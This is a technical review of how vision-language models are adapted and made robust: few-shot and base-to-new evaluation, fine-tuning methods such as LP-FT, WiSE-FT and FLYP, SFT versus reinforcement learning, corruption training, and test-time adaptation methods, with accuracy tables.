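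A model adapted to some classes may later have to recognise others for which it has no examples. Base-to-new testing measures how well it does this. Researchers adapt the model to half of a dataset's classes, called the base classes, and test it on both halves. They combine the two accuracies, a and b, into a harmonic mean:

$$H=\frac{2ab}{a+b}$$

A gain on the base classes can hide an equally serious loss on the new classes. A model that scores 82% on base classes and 64% on new ones has a harmonic mean of 71.9% across the two scores, about the same as a model that scores 72% on both.

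*Auxiliary Descriptive Knowledge for Few-Shot Adaptation of Vision-Language Model* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2025) compares methods on both kinds of test, using a larger CLIP encoder, ViT-B/16, and the same 11 datasets. The columns are not comparable, because the base-to-new test probably gives the model fewer classes to choose from.

| Method | Accuracy when all classes have examples | Harmonic mean of base and new classes |
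|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 65.1 | 71.7 |
| CoOp | 80.0 | 71.7 |
| CoCoOp | 75.3 | 75.8 |
| KgCoOp | 77.3 | 77.0 |
| ProGrad | 79.9 | 76.2 |
| CLIP-LoRA | 83.5 | 79.4 |
| CLIP-LoRA with class descriptions | 84.0 | 80.8 |

CoOp gained 15 points when every class had examples, but the harmonic mean of its accuracies on base and new classes was no higher than that of zero-shot CLIP. It must have improved on the base classes, so it must have become worse on the new ones. Its learned vectors suit the classes in the examples, and the model places the same vectors before the names of unfamiliar classes. With Tip-Adapter, if old and new classes compete, an old class that looks similar to a new one has an advantage because the new class has no stored examples to raise its score.

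*Generalizing Vision-Language Models to Novel Domains* describes several methods that limit this loss by keeping the learned prompts more general. CoCoOp adjusts the prompt to each image, KgCoOp keeps it close to the ordinary wording, and ProGrad aligns the training updates with the model's existing knowledge. CoCoOp and KgCoOp lost some accuracy when all classes had examples, while ProGrad lost almost none. CLIP-LoRA did better than all of them on both tests, but its lead is uncertain because Lee and colleagues retrained it with a separate training stage for the classifier and did not retrain the prompt methods.

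Better text can partly replace missing images. Lee and colleagues added GPT-4's descriptions of each class to the class names. For example, "biplane wing" describes a visible feature of an aircraft whose name, "DH-82", gives CLIP little information. On aircraft, the descriptions raised the harmonic mean of CLIP-LoRA from 39.2 to 43.4. On pets, where CLIP already recognizes breed names well, the mean changed from 95.9 to 95.8. Averaged over all datasets, the gain was 1.4 points in the base-to-new test and 0.5 when every class had examples, as one would expect if text matters more where images are missing.

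Few-shot adaptation can also harm a model when the classes stay the same but the pictures change. With 16 ImageNet photographs per class, the linear classifier that started from class names raised ViT-B/16's accuracy on ImageNet from 68.7% to 69.7%. On four shifted versions of ImageNet, it lowered average accuracy from 57.2% to 53.7%, and Tip-Adapter with fixed settings lowered it to 41.6%. Of the seven adaptation methods that Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues tested this way, only CLAP did better than zero-shot CLIP on the shifted images, with 60.0%. CLAP's penalty for moving away from the class names probably explains its better result, since a word like "dog" applies to a sketch as well as a photograph.

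### One example in an unfamiliar domain

Most of the 11 standard datasets show things that are common on the web. In *Inductive Visual Logic for Few-Shot Out-Of-Distribution Adaptation in VLMs* (September 2026), Chen, Ho and colleagues tested less familiar images, including retinal scans, maps of faults on semiconductor wafers, and industrial defects in 15 kinds of object and surface, such as a cut lead on a transistor. In a fourth test, the model has to identify a Pokémon's type, such as fire or water, from its picture. The table shows the accuracy of a small CLIP model, ViT-B/32, in per cent. The two adapted versions had one example per class.

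| Test | Zero-shot CLIP | Tip-Adapter | CoOp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial defects, average | 22.6 | 38.1 | 34.5 |
| Retinal scans | 12.3 | 32.9 | 32.3 |
| Semiconductor wafers | 13.5 | 36.8 | 23.1 |
| Pokémon types | 42.5 | 36.1 | 27.8 |

Tip-Adapter raised accuracy by 15 to 23 points on the three technical tests, far more than the first example adds on the standard datasets. The class names gave CLIP little help on these tests, so even one picture improved accuracy a lot. Tip-Adapter's accuracy was still far too low for inspecting products or diagnosing patients. On Pokémon, both methods lowered accuracy. Creatures of the same type can look very different, so a creature's resemblance to a single example is poor evidence of its type.

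The average for industrial defects combines very different results for different products. Tip-Adapter raised accuracy on wood from 13.7% to 57.5% but left it at 12.6% on transistors. CoOp did better than Tip-Adapter on tiles (81.1% against 45.9%) but worse on metal grids (13.9% against 44.4%). All methods used the same fixed examples, so the results do not show how much accuracy would change with different ones. With one photograph per class, a different choice could well change which method does better on a given product.

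Fine-tuning a multimodal language model on one example per class was even less reliable. The accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B rose by 36.9 points on transistors but fell by 27.5 on toothbrushes, and the average gain over the 15 categories was only 0.9 points. On four collections of pets, cars, flowers and aircraft, the same procedure added 18.6 points on average. The toothbrush result may be less dramatic than it looks, because each method was probably giving the same answer for every image. Several other methods scored exactly 72.5% there and the fine-tuned model scored 27.5%, as would happen if they always gave the more common of the two possible answers, good or defective, and the fine-tuned model always gave the other.

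Chen and colleagues argue that standard adaptation fails in such domains because the encoder never learned the necessary visual features. Their alternative has the model describe the examples in words, then builds a list of traits for each class and looks for those traits in new images, without changing the model's weights. With Qwen2.5-VL, it scored 46.1% on industrial defects, compared with 40.4% without examples and 41.3% after fine-tuning. It scored only 11.6% on transistors, because the model mistook the normal curve of the metal leads for the defect "bent lead".

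The CLIP results contradict the strongest form of their argument. Tip-Adapter raised accuracy on wafers from 13.5% to 36.8% without changing the encoder, so CLIP's vectors must already contain some information that separates the faults. The trait method reached only 16.5% on wafers with Qwen2.5-VL and 17.2% with LLaVA-1.6. These models use different encoders from the small CLIP model, so the features may be missing only in particular models, not for wafers in general.

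Chen and colleagues suggest two measurements to judge, before any adaptation, whether a few examples are likely to help. The first is how far the encoder's vectors for the new images lie from those for ordinary photographs. The second groups the new images' vectors by similarity alone and scores how well the groups match the correct classes, from 0 to 1. Flowers score 0.975 on the second measure and Pokémon types 0.196. The two measures separate the four familiar collections from the rest, but the second predicts poorly among industrial defects. Tiles score 0.875, yet fine-tuning lowered accuracy on them by 9 points, while transistors score 0.283 and gained the most. Calculating the second measure also requires correct labels for the whole collection, which someone with one example per class does not have.

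## Why does fine-tuning reduce robustness, and how can the loss be limited?

Fine-tuning a pretrained model on one dataset usually makes it more accurate on similar data but can make it less accurate on other data. In *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned a large CLIP model on ImageNet, which raised its accuracy there from 76.6% to 86.2% but lowered its average accuracy on five test sets with distribution shifts from 73.4% to 68.6%. The effect depended on the kind of shift. Accuracy rose from 70.5% to 76.8% on ImageNetV2, which closely resembles ImageNet, and fell from 77.7% to 65.4% on ImageNet-A.

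### How fine-tuning distorts features

*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar et al., 2022) compares full fine-tuning with linear probing, which trains only the output layer and leaves the encoder unchanged. The experiments used CLIP and several encoders trained only on images. Full fine-tuning had higher average accuracy than linear probing on the original data (85.1% vs. 82.9%) but lower average accuracy on ten shifted test sets (59.3% vs. 66.2%).

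Their explanation starts from a simplified model. The encoder is a matrix B that turns an input x into features, and the output layer w turns the features into a prediction, wᵀBx. For a training example with the correct answer y, the gradient of the squared error with respect to the encoder is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial B}\,(y-w^{\top}Bx)^2=-2\,(y-w^{\top}Bx)\;w\,x^{\top}$$

The encoder's gradient is the product of the error, the output layer and the input xᵀ. A new task normally needs a new output layer, which starts with random weights, so the early errors are large and change the encoder before the output layer has learned anything useful. Because the gradient includes xᵀ, the encoder changes only along directions in which the training inputs vary. The output layer adapts to the changed features and then no longer fits the features that stayed the same.

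A small example shows the effect. Suppose the correct answer is always x₁ + x₂, and the pretrained encoder computes the feature b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ with b₁ = b₂ = 1, so the feature already equals the correct answer. The output layer multiplies this feature by a single number w, which should be 1 but starts at 2. All the training examples have x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.

Linear probing lowers w to 1, which makes the model correct for every input. Fine-tuning in very small steps changes both w and b₁ until their product is 1, ending at about w = 1.82 and b₁ = 0.55. Because the training examples never involve x₂, b₂ stays at 1, so the model predicts 1.82 instead of 1 for an input with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1.

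The remedy is to train the output layer first and the whole model afterwards, a sequence known as LP-FT (linear probing, then fine-tuning). In the example, linear probing has already reduced the error to zero, so fine-tuning does not change b₁. In the experiments, LP-FT averaged 85.7% accuracy on the original data and 68.9% on the shifted data, better than either method alone.

Stopping fine-tuning early is not enough to preserve robustness. Kumar and colleagues prove that in their linear model, if the pretrained features are good, fine-tuning from a random output layer does worse than linear probing on shifted data at every stage of training. They found a similar pattern in real networks, where fine-tuning averaged 61.3% accuracy on shifted data and linear probing 67.1%, even when they chose the stopping point and learning rate using the shifted test data.

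The direct evidence for uneven distortion is weaker. In one test, the training images included black bears and the shifted images included polar bears. Fine-tuning moved the features of images like the training images by an average distance of 0.0188 and the features of the shifted images by 0.0167. The second distance is smaller, as predicted, but only by about 11%. LP-FT moved both by about 0.001, so it may help mainly because it changes the encoder less in every direction.

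A random output layer also cannot be the only cause, because Wortsman and colleagues' models started from CLIP's text vectors for the class names and still lost accuracy under shift. Their fine-tuned ViT-B/16 model averaged about 55% on four of the shifted ImageNet sets, down from 59% before fine-tuning. Kumar and colleagues fine-tuned the same encoder, apparently with a random output layer, and it averaged about 48%. Starting from the text vectors seems to prevent part of the loss, although the two studies used different training settings.

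### When full fine-tuning is better

Fine-tuning can also improve accuracy on shifted data, especially if the pretrained features are poor or the shift is small. When Kumar and colleagues used a weaker encoder for the animal images, fine-tuning scored 71% on the shifted images and linear probing scored 66%. On CIFAR-10.1, a close copy of the CIFAR-10 test set of small photographs, fine-tuning scored 92.3% and linear probing 82.7%.

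On satellite images, whether fine-tuning or linear probing does better seems to depend on the pretraining. Kumar and colleagues used an encoder pretrained on unlabelled images from the FMoW collection, and linear probing did better than fine-tuning on other continents, with 36.6% compared with 32.0%. *Finetune like you pretrain* (Goyal, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) started from CLIP, which recognises few FMoW images without further training. In that study fine-tuning did better, with 39.2% in the worst-performing region compared with 30.5% for linear probing. The scores are not comparable between the studies, because the training regions and the measures differ.

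### Averaging the old and new weights

Wortsman and colleagues' method, WiSE-FT, fine-tunes a model in the ordinary way and then mixes its weights with the original ones. If θ₀ stands for all the original weights and θ₁ for the fine-tuned ones, the new weights are

$$\theta=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_0+\alpha\,\theta_1$$

The model is the original at α = 0 and the fine-tuned one at α = 1. The result is a single model of the same size, so it takes no more compute to run. The table shows accuracy in per cent for CLIP ViT-B/16, fine-tuned on ImageNet.

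| α | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-A | Average of five shifted sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68.3 | 61.9 | 49.8 | 58.1 |
| 0.25 | 77.8 | 69.9 | 54.6 | 63.0 |
| 0.4 | 80.5 | 72.1 | 53.8 | 63.5 |
| 0.5 | 81.7 | 72.8 | 52.2 | 63.0 |
| 0.7 | 82.6 | 73.2 | 47.4 | 60.6 |
| 1 | 81.3 | 70.9 | 36.7 | 53.8 |

The equal mixture (α = 0.5) was more accurate than either model it combined, on both ImageNet and the shifted sets. As α increased, most of the gain on ImageNet came before 0.5, while accuracy on shifted images fell mostly after that point.

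If fine-tuning changes only the output layer, averaging the weights is the same as averaging the two models' scores. For an image vector v and the weights w₀ and w₁ of one class,

$$v\cdot\big((1-\alpha)w_0+\alpha w_1\big)=(1-\alpha)\,v\cdot w_0+\alpha\,v\cdot w_1$$

Averaging scores helps when the models make different mistakes and each is more confident where it is more often right. Suppose the original model scores a sketch of a dog 5 for "dog" and 2 for "cat", while the fine-tuned model scores it 2 and 3. The averages are 3.5 and 2.5, so the averaged model correctly answers "dog". Wortsman and colleagues found this difference in confidence. The original model had larger margins between its top two classes on shifted images, and the fine-tuned model had larger margins on ImageNet.

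This argument doesn't apply to a whole network, because its output is not a linear function of its weights. Averaging two networks trained separately from random weights typically gives a useless model. Averaging seems to work here because fine-tuning starts from θ₀ and stays close enough to it that accuracy remains high along the straight line between the two sets of weights. Earlier researchers had seen the same with pairs of models fine-tuned from a common start, but why accuracy stays high along the line is still an open question.

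The method also needs an original model that can already do the task. Encoders trained only on images cannot build an initial classifier from class names, so *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2023) instead averages a linear-probed model with its LP-FT version.

### Fine-tuning with the original loss

Ordinary fine-tuning replaces CLIP's contrastive loss with a classification loss and usually trains only the image encoder. FLYP, a method from Goyal and colleagues, keeps the contrastive loss. It turns each label into a caption such as "a photo of a lemon" and continues to train both encoders on the image-caption pairs. Li and colleagues note in their survey that tuning on too little data may disturb the match between image and text vectors, which is one reason to expect FLYP to help.

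All methods in the table use the same encoder. The iWildCam scores are F1 scores for recognising animals. The averaged versions use the α that gave the best accuracy on held-out data from the original distribution.

| Method | ImageNet | Five shifted sets | iWildCam, same cameras | iWildCam, new cameras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 68.3 | 58.7 | 8.7 | 11.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 81.4 | 54.8 | 48.1 | 35.0 |
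| LP-FT | 81.8 | 60.5 | 49.7 | 34.7 |
| FLYP | 82.6 | 60.2 | 52.2 | 35.6 |
| Fine-tuning, averaged | 82.5 | 61.3 | 48.1 | 35.0 |
| LP-FT, averaged | 82.1 | 61.8 | 50.2 | 35.7 |
| FLYP, averaged | 82.9 | 63.2 | 52.5 | 37.1 |

FLYP was the most accurate on the original data. On the shifted ImageNet sets, it was no better than LP-FT until Goyal and colleagues averaged its weights with those of the original model. Its lead on new cameras is uncertain because its 95% interval there is ±1.2 points.

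It is unclear why the contrastive loss helps. Training the text encoder is not the whole explanation, because switching to a classification loss while still training both encoders lowered iWildCam scores by 2 points on the same cameras and 0.6 on new ones. As in pretraining, the contrastive loss also pushes an image away from other captions in the batch that fit it. For tumour images, which have only two classes, about half of the other captions fit, yet changing the loss to stop pushing the image away from them lowered accuracy by 1.3 points. Goyal and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning should match pretraining exactly, but they describe the effect as poorly understood.

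Later results make the differences between these methods look small. Chen, Ahmad and colleagues reran FLYP in *One Last Attention for Your Vision-Language Model* (2025) and got an average of 59.5% on the shifted sets instead of 60.2%, mostly because its accuracy on ObjectNet was 4 points lower. That 0.7-point drop is larger than the gap between FLYP and LP-FT. The paper's own method trains a small attention layer that reweights the comparison between image and text, then fine-tunes everything. It reached 61.3% on the shifted sets and 81.4% on ImageNet. In 2022, ordinary fine-tuning with averaged weights had already matched that result on the shifted sets and scored about a point higher on ImageNet.

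### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

For multimodal language models, the best-known comparison is between two kinds of further training. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce given answers token by token. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers y and training makes those with a high reward r more likely. With an image v and a question q, SFT minimises the loss on the left and RL maximises the average reward on the right:

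$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}=-\sum_i\log p(y_i\mid y_1,\dots,y_{i-1},v,q),\qquad J_{\text{RL}}=E_{y\sim p}\,[\,r(y)\,]$$

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai et al., 2025) compares further SFT with RL, using equal computation, on Llama-3.2-Vision-11B after some initial SFT. In one task, the model is shown four playing cards and must combine their values into an equation that equals 24. In the other, it follows directions through a city using street photographs. A program checks each answer and reports any error to the model so it can try again.

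The researchers then changed either the images or the rules. The table shows success rates in per cent, except in the last row, which shows the share of correct steps.

| Training condition → test condition | Shared start | More SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black cards → red cards | 23.6 | 13.7 | 41.2 |
| New York → other cities | 16.7 | 11.1 | 77.8 |
| Jack, queen and king count as 10 → as 11, 12 and 13 | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
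| Compass directions → left and right | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

RL improved both the results in all four tests and the model's reading of the cards, while further SFT made both worse. Chu and colleagues suggest that SFT overfits to the reasoning, which takes up many more tokens than the card values. If an answer has four tokens for the cards and 40 for the arithmetic, about a tenth of the loss terms concern reading the image. With RL, one misread card usually makes the whole answer fail.

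The experiments don't fully support the title's claim. SFT did badly on the picture version of the card game even when the colours and rules stayed the same, and ten more runs with other settings did not fix this. Its low score on red cards is therefore poor evidence of memorisation. The percentages for the other cities are consistent with a test of only 18 routes. If so, SFT reduced the number of successes from three to two, which is well within chance, while RL raised it from three to 14, which is much harder to attribute to chance. SFT's large drops after a change of rules are better evidence against it than either visual test.

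RL's advantage depended on the set-up too. In a text version of the card game, RL failed without the initial SFT because the model's answers were too disorganised to earn rewards. It also could not restore performance after too much SFT. RL raised the score under new rules by only 0.5 points with one attempt per problem, compared with 6.0 points with ten.

A later paper, *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026), attributes part of the difference to the training data and proposes to narrow it by filtering the SFT examples. It also cites evidence that small models trained on a stronger model's answers can reason better than models trained with RL. That finding concerns reasoning ability, so it doesn't show that SFT is as robust as RL to changed images.

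The two approaches can also be combined. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) applied WiSE-FT to text-only models after SFT and then continued with RL. Starting RL from the averaged weights gave higher accuracy with less data than starting from an early or late SFT checkpoint. A similar test with images would show whether averaging also protects a multimodal language model from the losses that Chu and colleagues found.

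### Choosing the settings without shifted data

All these methods have settings that affect robustness, and accuracy on the original data is a poor guide for choosing them. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP with two learning rates, one ten times the other. The resulting models differed in accuracy by 0.3 points on ImageNet but by up to 8 points on shifted data.

The mixing weight α is easier to set, because trying another value requires no new training. Wortsman and colleagues recommend α = 0.5, which came within half a point of the best average on the shifted ImageNet sets. But they had to test on those sets to learn this, and the best value varies between them. For ViT-B/16, it was about 0.7 on ImageNetV2 and 0.3 on ImageNet-A.

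Choosing α by accuracy on the original data can remove the benefit of averaging. With α = 0.5, Wortsman and colleagues gained 3.5 points under shift on FMoW and 6.2 on iWildCam, and lost at most 0.3 points on the original data. When Goyal and colleagues chose α by accuracy on the original data, averaging did not improve ordinary fine-tuning on either dataset. Their smaller encoder may explain some of the difference, but allowing no loss on the original data would also rule out a mixture that loses 0.3 points there and gains 6 under shift.

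A developer could instead choose the lowest α whose accuracy on the original data is within, say, one point of the best. For ViT-B/16 on ImageNet, this rule selects α = 0.5, which gives 63.0% accuracy on the shifted sets, compared with 60.6% for α = 0.7, one of the values with the highest ImageNet accuracy. The rule makes sense only if the original model is already good at the task, which CLIP was not on FMoW or iWildCam.

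Even a small labelled sample from the new conditions would help. With 200 images and an accuracy of about 65%, the standard error is 3.4 points, which is small enough to detect a loss like the 12 points on ImageNet-A but too large to choose between α = 0.4 and α = 0.5.

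## Can models be trained for degraded inputs, or adapt to them in use?

A developer can train a model on degraded images before releasing it, or the model can adjust to new images during use, usually without being given the right answers. Both approaches can raise accuracy, but many of the gains are small and some require a lot of computation.

### Training on corrupted images

The simplest way to prepare a model for degraded inputs, such as foggy images, is to include them in its training data. The developer applies random corruptions to the training images, keeps the captions or answers unchanged, and trains as usual.

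Augmenting images works only if the text still fits the altered image. Mirroring a photograph can falsify a caption that mentions left or right. If blur makes the lettering on a sign unreadable, a caption that quotes it trains the model to guess. Careless augmentation can create the same kind of mismatched image-text pairs that developers try to filter out of web data.

Another technique makes a new training pair from two existing ones, by blending the images and joining the captions:

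$$v'=\lambda v_a+(1-\lambda)v_b,\qquad t'=t_a\ \text{followed by}\ t_b$$

With λ = 0.5, a photograph of a stop sign and one of a dog become a double exposure with the caption "a stop sign, a dog on a sofa". The caption is still true, and the model has to recognise faint, overlapping objects. But a double exposure does not look much like fog or sensor noise.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VisMoDAI*, present a tool for finding the images and corruptions that cause an image-captioning model to fail. They warn that developers often corrupt a whole dataset indiscriminately, which can lower performance, and suggest choosing the augmentation to fit the model's failures.

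There is little direct evidence on whether vision-language models trained on some corruptions cope better with others. Results from the robot models in LIBERO-Plus suggest that the benefit may be narrow, since extra training that included moved cameras but not new starting positions helped much more with the cameras. A clear test for image corruption would be to train a model without one family of corruptions, such as all kinds of blur, and then test it on that family.

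### Robust-U1

A model can also learn to restore a damaged image before it answers. In *Robust-U1*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained BAGEL, an open model that interprets and generates images, to do this in three stages.

In the first stage, the model learned to reconstruct clean images from 750,000 pairs of corrupted and clean ones, using the corruptions of ImageNet-C. The second stage used reinforcement learning on several reconstructions of each image. One reward was the structural similarity index, which compares the brightness, contrast and structure of small patches in the reconstruction and the clean original. The other used the cosine similarity s between the CLIP vectors of the two images:

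$$R=e^{-\alpha(1-s)},\qquad \alpha=5$$

A perfect match scores 1, and a similarity of 0.9 scores 0.61. In the third stage, the model learned to answer questions using both the damaged image and its own reconstruction of it. The training answers included written reasoning.

The main test was R-Bench, a benchmark of realistic image degradation. The table gives scores from 0 to 1, averaged over three levels of severity.

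| Task | BAGEL | Robust-U1 |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | 0.652 | 0.715 |
| Open questions | 0.626 | 0.706 |
| Captions | 0.454 | 0.799 |
| Overall | 0.577 | 0.740 |

About 70% of the overall gain comes from captions, which GPT-3.5-turbo graded by comparing them with reference texts. Different wording could raise the caption score even if the model's perception of the images did not improve. When GPT-4o graded the captions of the most degraded images, Robust-U1's score fell from 0.764 to 0.644. Tang and colleagues apparently did not have GPT-4o grade the other models, so Robust-U1's lead under this stricter grading is uncertain. The gains of 6 to 8 points on questions are better evidence of improved perception.

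On three other benchmarks, the researchers added degradation to the images. At full strength, it lowered BAGEL's accuracy on MMStar by 6.5 points and Robust-U1's by 3.3. On RealWorldQA, BAGEL lost 5.6 points and Robust-U1 lost 5.4. Robust-U1 was about 4 points more accurate than BAGEL on that benchmark even with clean images, so its training had improved its general accuracy there more than its robustness.

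Reconstruction training helped even without the third stage. The first stage made the reconstructions look much cleaner but raised the R-Bench score only from 0.577 to 0.597. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 0.662. Tang and colleagues report a larger gain from reinforcement learning, about 13 points, but that figure appears to include the third stage.

Training took 2,144 GPU-hours, about 90% of them in the first stage. Each answer took 55 seconds, compared with 1.8 seconds for a standard model, because the model generates an image in 50 steps before it answers. A version that restores only images it classifies as corrupted took 24.6 seconds and scored 0.708. That is still far too slow for use in a vehicle, though it might be acceptable for processing a batch of old scans.

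The greatest risk is that the model invents detail. Tang and colleagues mention an unreadable licence plate that is reconstructed with a sharp but false number. To measure the harm, they compared the model's answers from its reconstructions with its answers from the clean originals. In 4.1% of cases, the model was right from the original but wrong from the reconstruction, compared with 15.6% for BAGEL before the training. These figures also include errors caused by detail that the reconstruction failed to recover, and they leave out invented detail that was irrelevant to the question. Neither reward seems well suited to preventing a false number, since changing a few digits alters few patches and probably has little effect on the CLIP vector.

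Results on R-Bench suggest that training on synthetic corruption can help with realistic damage. However, Tang and colleagues caution that the difference between synthetic and real corruption may limit the benefit, and that they have not fully explored rare distortions.

### Test-time prompt tuning

*Adapting Vision-Language Models Without Labels* (Dong, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes methods that adapt to one batch of test images from methods that keep adapting to a stream of them. Test-time prompt tuning (TPT), from *Test-Time Prompt Tuning for Zero-Shot Generalization in Vision-Language Models* (Shu, Nie and colleagues, 2022), is of the first kind and adapts to a single image. Like CoOp, it trains the vectors that come before the class name in CLIP's text input, but without labels.

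TPT first makes many altered views of the image, typically 64, by cropping it at random or changing it in other ways. It computes the class probabilities for each view and keeps the most confident tenth, because a crop that shows only sky says nothing about a road sign. It then averages the predictions for this set S of views and adjusts the prompt θ to lower the entropy of the average:

$$\bar p_\theta(y)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}p_\theta(y\mid v_i),\qquad \mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\sum_y \bar p_\theta(y)\log\bar p_\theta(y)$$

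Finally, it classifies the original image with the adjusted prompt and starts afresh for the next image.

Suppose the image is the Japanese stop sign, the only classes are "stop" and "give way", and the confident crops show mainly the triangular outline. Their average prediction gives "give way" a probability q of 0.7. If z is the logarithm of q/(1 − q), a step that lowers the entropy changes z in proportion to

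$$-\frac{d\mathcal{L}}{dz}=z\,q\,(1-q)$$

This has the same sign as z, so the step always raises the probability of the likelier answer. Here, a step size of 5 raises z from 0.85 to 1.74. The entropy falls from 0.61 to 0.42, which is the method's objective, but the probability of the wrong answer, "give way", rises from 0.70 to 0.85.

The answer itself can change when the confident predictions from crops differ from the prediction for the whole image. If the model correctly answered "stop" for the whole photograph with a probability of 0.55, adjusting the prompt to the crops could make the answer wrong. The same adjustment corrects mistakes when the crop predictions are right.

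Shu and colleagues report that TPT improved on CLIP by an average of 3.6 points on natural distribution shifts, and by as much as 6.9 points on ImageNet-A. But Bang, Ahn and colleagues (2026) later found, in *Training-Free Active Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language Models*, that TPT lowered accuracy on ImageNet-A from 54.7% to 53.0%. Their CLIP baseline, without adaptation, was nearly 5 points more accurate on ImageNet-A than the one in the WiSE-FT study, which used the same type of encoder. The choice of starting prompt may therefore explain much of the disagreement between the two TPT results.

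The harm to calibration is clearer than any harm to accuracy. In *Rethinking the Test-Time Prompt Tuning Objective from the Perspective of Calibration* (Choi, Jang and colleagues, 2026), TPT raised average accuracy on ten datasets from 63.4% to 64.6%, but the average gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 4.7 to 11.7 points. Methods that adjust other parts of the model with a similar objective run the same risk. Examples include VQ-TTT and the method in *Test-Time Low Rank Adaptation via Confidence Maximization for Zero-Shot Generalization* (Imam, Gani and colleagues, 2024), which updates the encoder's attention weights instead of the prompt.

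Choi and colleagues replace the entropy with a measure of how far the prediction for the original image, p, is from the average of the views:

$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_y \bar p(y)\log\frac{\bar p(y)}{p(y)}$$

Before averaging, the method sharpens the predictions of very confident views and flattens the others. In the road sign example, the new objective would move the original prediction towards the views' average but not push it beyond that. The answer might still be wrong, but it would be less confident. Across the ten datasets, the method reached 65.7% accuracy and reduced the confidence gap to 3.7 points.

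### Storing confident predictions

Cache-based methods adapt to a stream of test images without changing the prompt or the weights. The best known, TDA, works much like Tip-Adapter, except that it stores earlier test images that the model classified confidently, along with their predicted labels. It then uses them to help classify later images.

In tests with CLIP ViT-B/16 by Bang and colleagues, TDA averaged 68.1% on ten datasets, compared with 61.9% for CLIP without adaptation. Much of this gain came from the prompts TDA normally uses, which people wrote for each dataset, rather than from its cache. With the generic prompt "a photo of a", TDA averaged only 64.5%.

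A cache can cause errors if the images arrive sorted by class. Suppose a vehicle has passed only give-way signs, and the cache holds three of them. The next sign is a stop sign, which CLIP scores 25.6 for "stop" and 25.0 for "give way". If the sign has a similarity of 0.8 to each stored image, Tip-Adapter's formula with β = 5.5 and α = 1 adds 3 × 0.33 ≈ 1.0 to "give way", which wins with 26.0. In a mixed stream, the cache would also hold stop signs, which would raise the score for "stop". If the model is confident in the wrong answer, it may also store this image under "give way", which will distort later predictions.

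After an abrupt change, such as driving into fog, a cache that keeps only the images with the most confident predictions may never replace its clear images, even though they no longer match the conditions. This is because the model tends to be less confident about foggy images. Emptying the cache would help, but only if the system detects the change.

These failures follow from the design, but it is uncertain how large they are in practice. A benchmark that shuffles its images would not reveal them, whereas a camera on a road or in a factory often records long runs of similar scenes.

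### Deciding when not to adapt

*To Adapt or Not to Adapt?* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) found that most images do not benefit from TPT. On datasets including ImageNet and EuroSAT, more than 90% of adaptations left a right answer right, left a wrong answer wrong, or turned a right answer into a wrong one.

They therefore propose adapting only when the views disagree. Their score adds up the views on which the model confidently gives the same answer as on the original image, with more weight for views whose probabilities are similar to the original's. If the score is high, the model keeps its first answer. Counting the agreeing views without weighting them worked almost as well.

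On ImageNet, skipping 85% of the adaptations reduced TPT's total running time from 7.76 to 2.55 hours and raised accuracy slightly, from 68.88% to 69.03%. Running time falls less for methods that are already fast. For example, STS, which adapts only a few parameters, went from 2.03 to 1.68 hours.

The rule seems better at finding images whose answer would stay the same than at predicting whether a change would help. On photographs of pets and aircraft, skipping images at random gave slightly higher accuracy than the rule (87.6% against 87.3% on pets, in a weighted average over skipping rates). TPT also lowered accuracy on only these two datasets in the tests by Choi and colleagues. If changing answers does more harm than good, a rule that keeps most of the changes will be less accurate than one that drops them at random.

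### Asking for a few labels

A person can supply information the model lacks. Bang and colleagues let the model request the correct label for up to 10% of the images. The model must answer for each image before it receives the label, so the label can help only with later images.

ACTOR leaves confident predictions unchanged. When the model is uncertain about an image, ACTOR finds the two most similar labelled images. If they share a label and their average similarity to the new image is at least 0.85, it uses that label. Otherwise, it requests the correct label and stores it. Once the budget for requests is used up, it also accepts the nearest image's label if that label is among the model's five most probable answers.

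Across the ten datasets, ACTOR raised the average accuracy of CLIP from 61.9% to 70.7% and that of TDA from 68.1% to 72.7%. The largest gain over plain CLIP was on EuroSAT, where accuracy rose from 44.3% to 80.6%. On ImageNetV2, accuracy stayed at about 60%. ImageNetV2 has 10,000 images in 1,000 classes, so the budget covers only one label per class on average, and the method needs two that agree. EuroSAT has only ten classes, so each gets many labels.

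Requiring the two labelled images to agree and to be close prevented many errors. Across five datasets, 5.3% of ACTOR's corrections replaced a right answer with a wrong one, compared with 13.7% for a majority vote among the five nearest labelled images. With the same labels, ACTOR also scored 1.6 and 3.2 points higher on the ten datasets than two versions of CoOp that trained during use. The comparison did not include the linear classifiers that outperformed CoOp in few-shot tests.

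ACTOR never requests labels for confident mistakes, so it cannot correct them. This may explain why adding TPT made the results worse. ACTOR averaged 70.7% with plain CLIP but 69.3% with TPT, and on EuroSAT it fell from 80.6% to 73.0%. With C-TPT, a version of TPT designed to limit overconfidence, the average was 70.3%. Labels may also arrive late, and in streams of about 2,000 images, long delays removed much of the benefit.

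### Is a stronger model the better choice?

The table gives average accuracy, in per cent, from Bang and colleagues' tests on ImageNet and four shifted versions of it. The times appear to be for the smaller encoder, ResNet-50.

| Method | CLIP ResNet-50 | CLIP ViT-B/16 | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 44.3 | 59.5 | 10 ms |
| TPT | 46.9 | 62.0 | 510 ms |
| TDA, generic prompt | 45.5 | 60.7 | 11 ms |
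| TDA, prompts for each dataset | 49.6 | 65.2 | 11 ms |
| The same, with 10% of labels | 50.8 | 66.4 | 11 ms |

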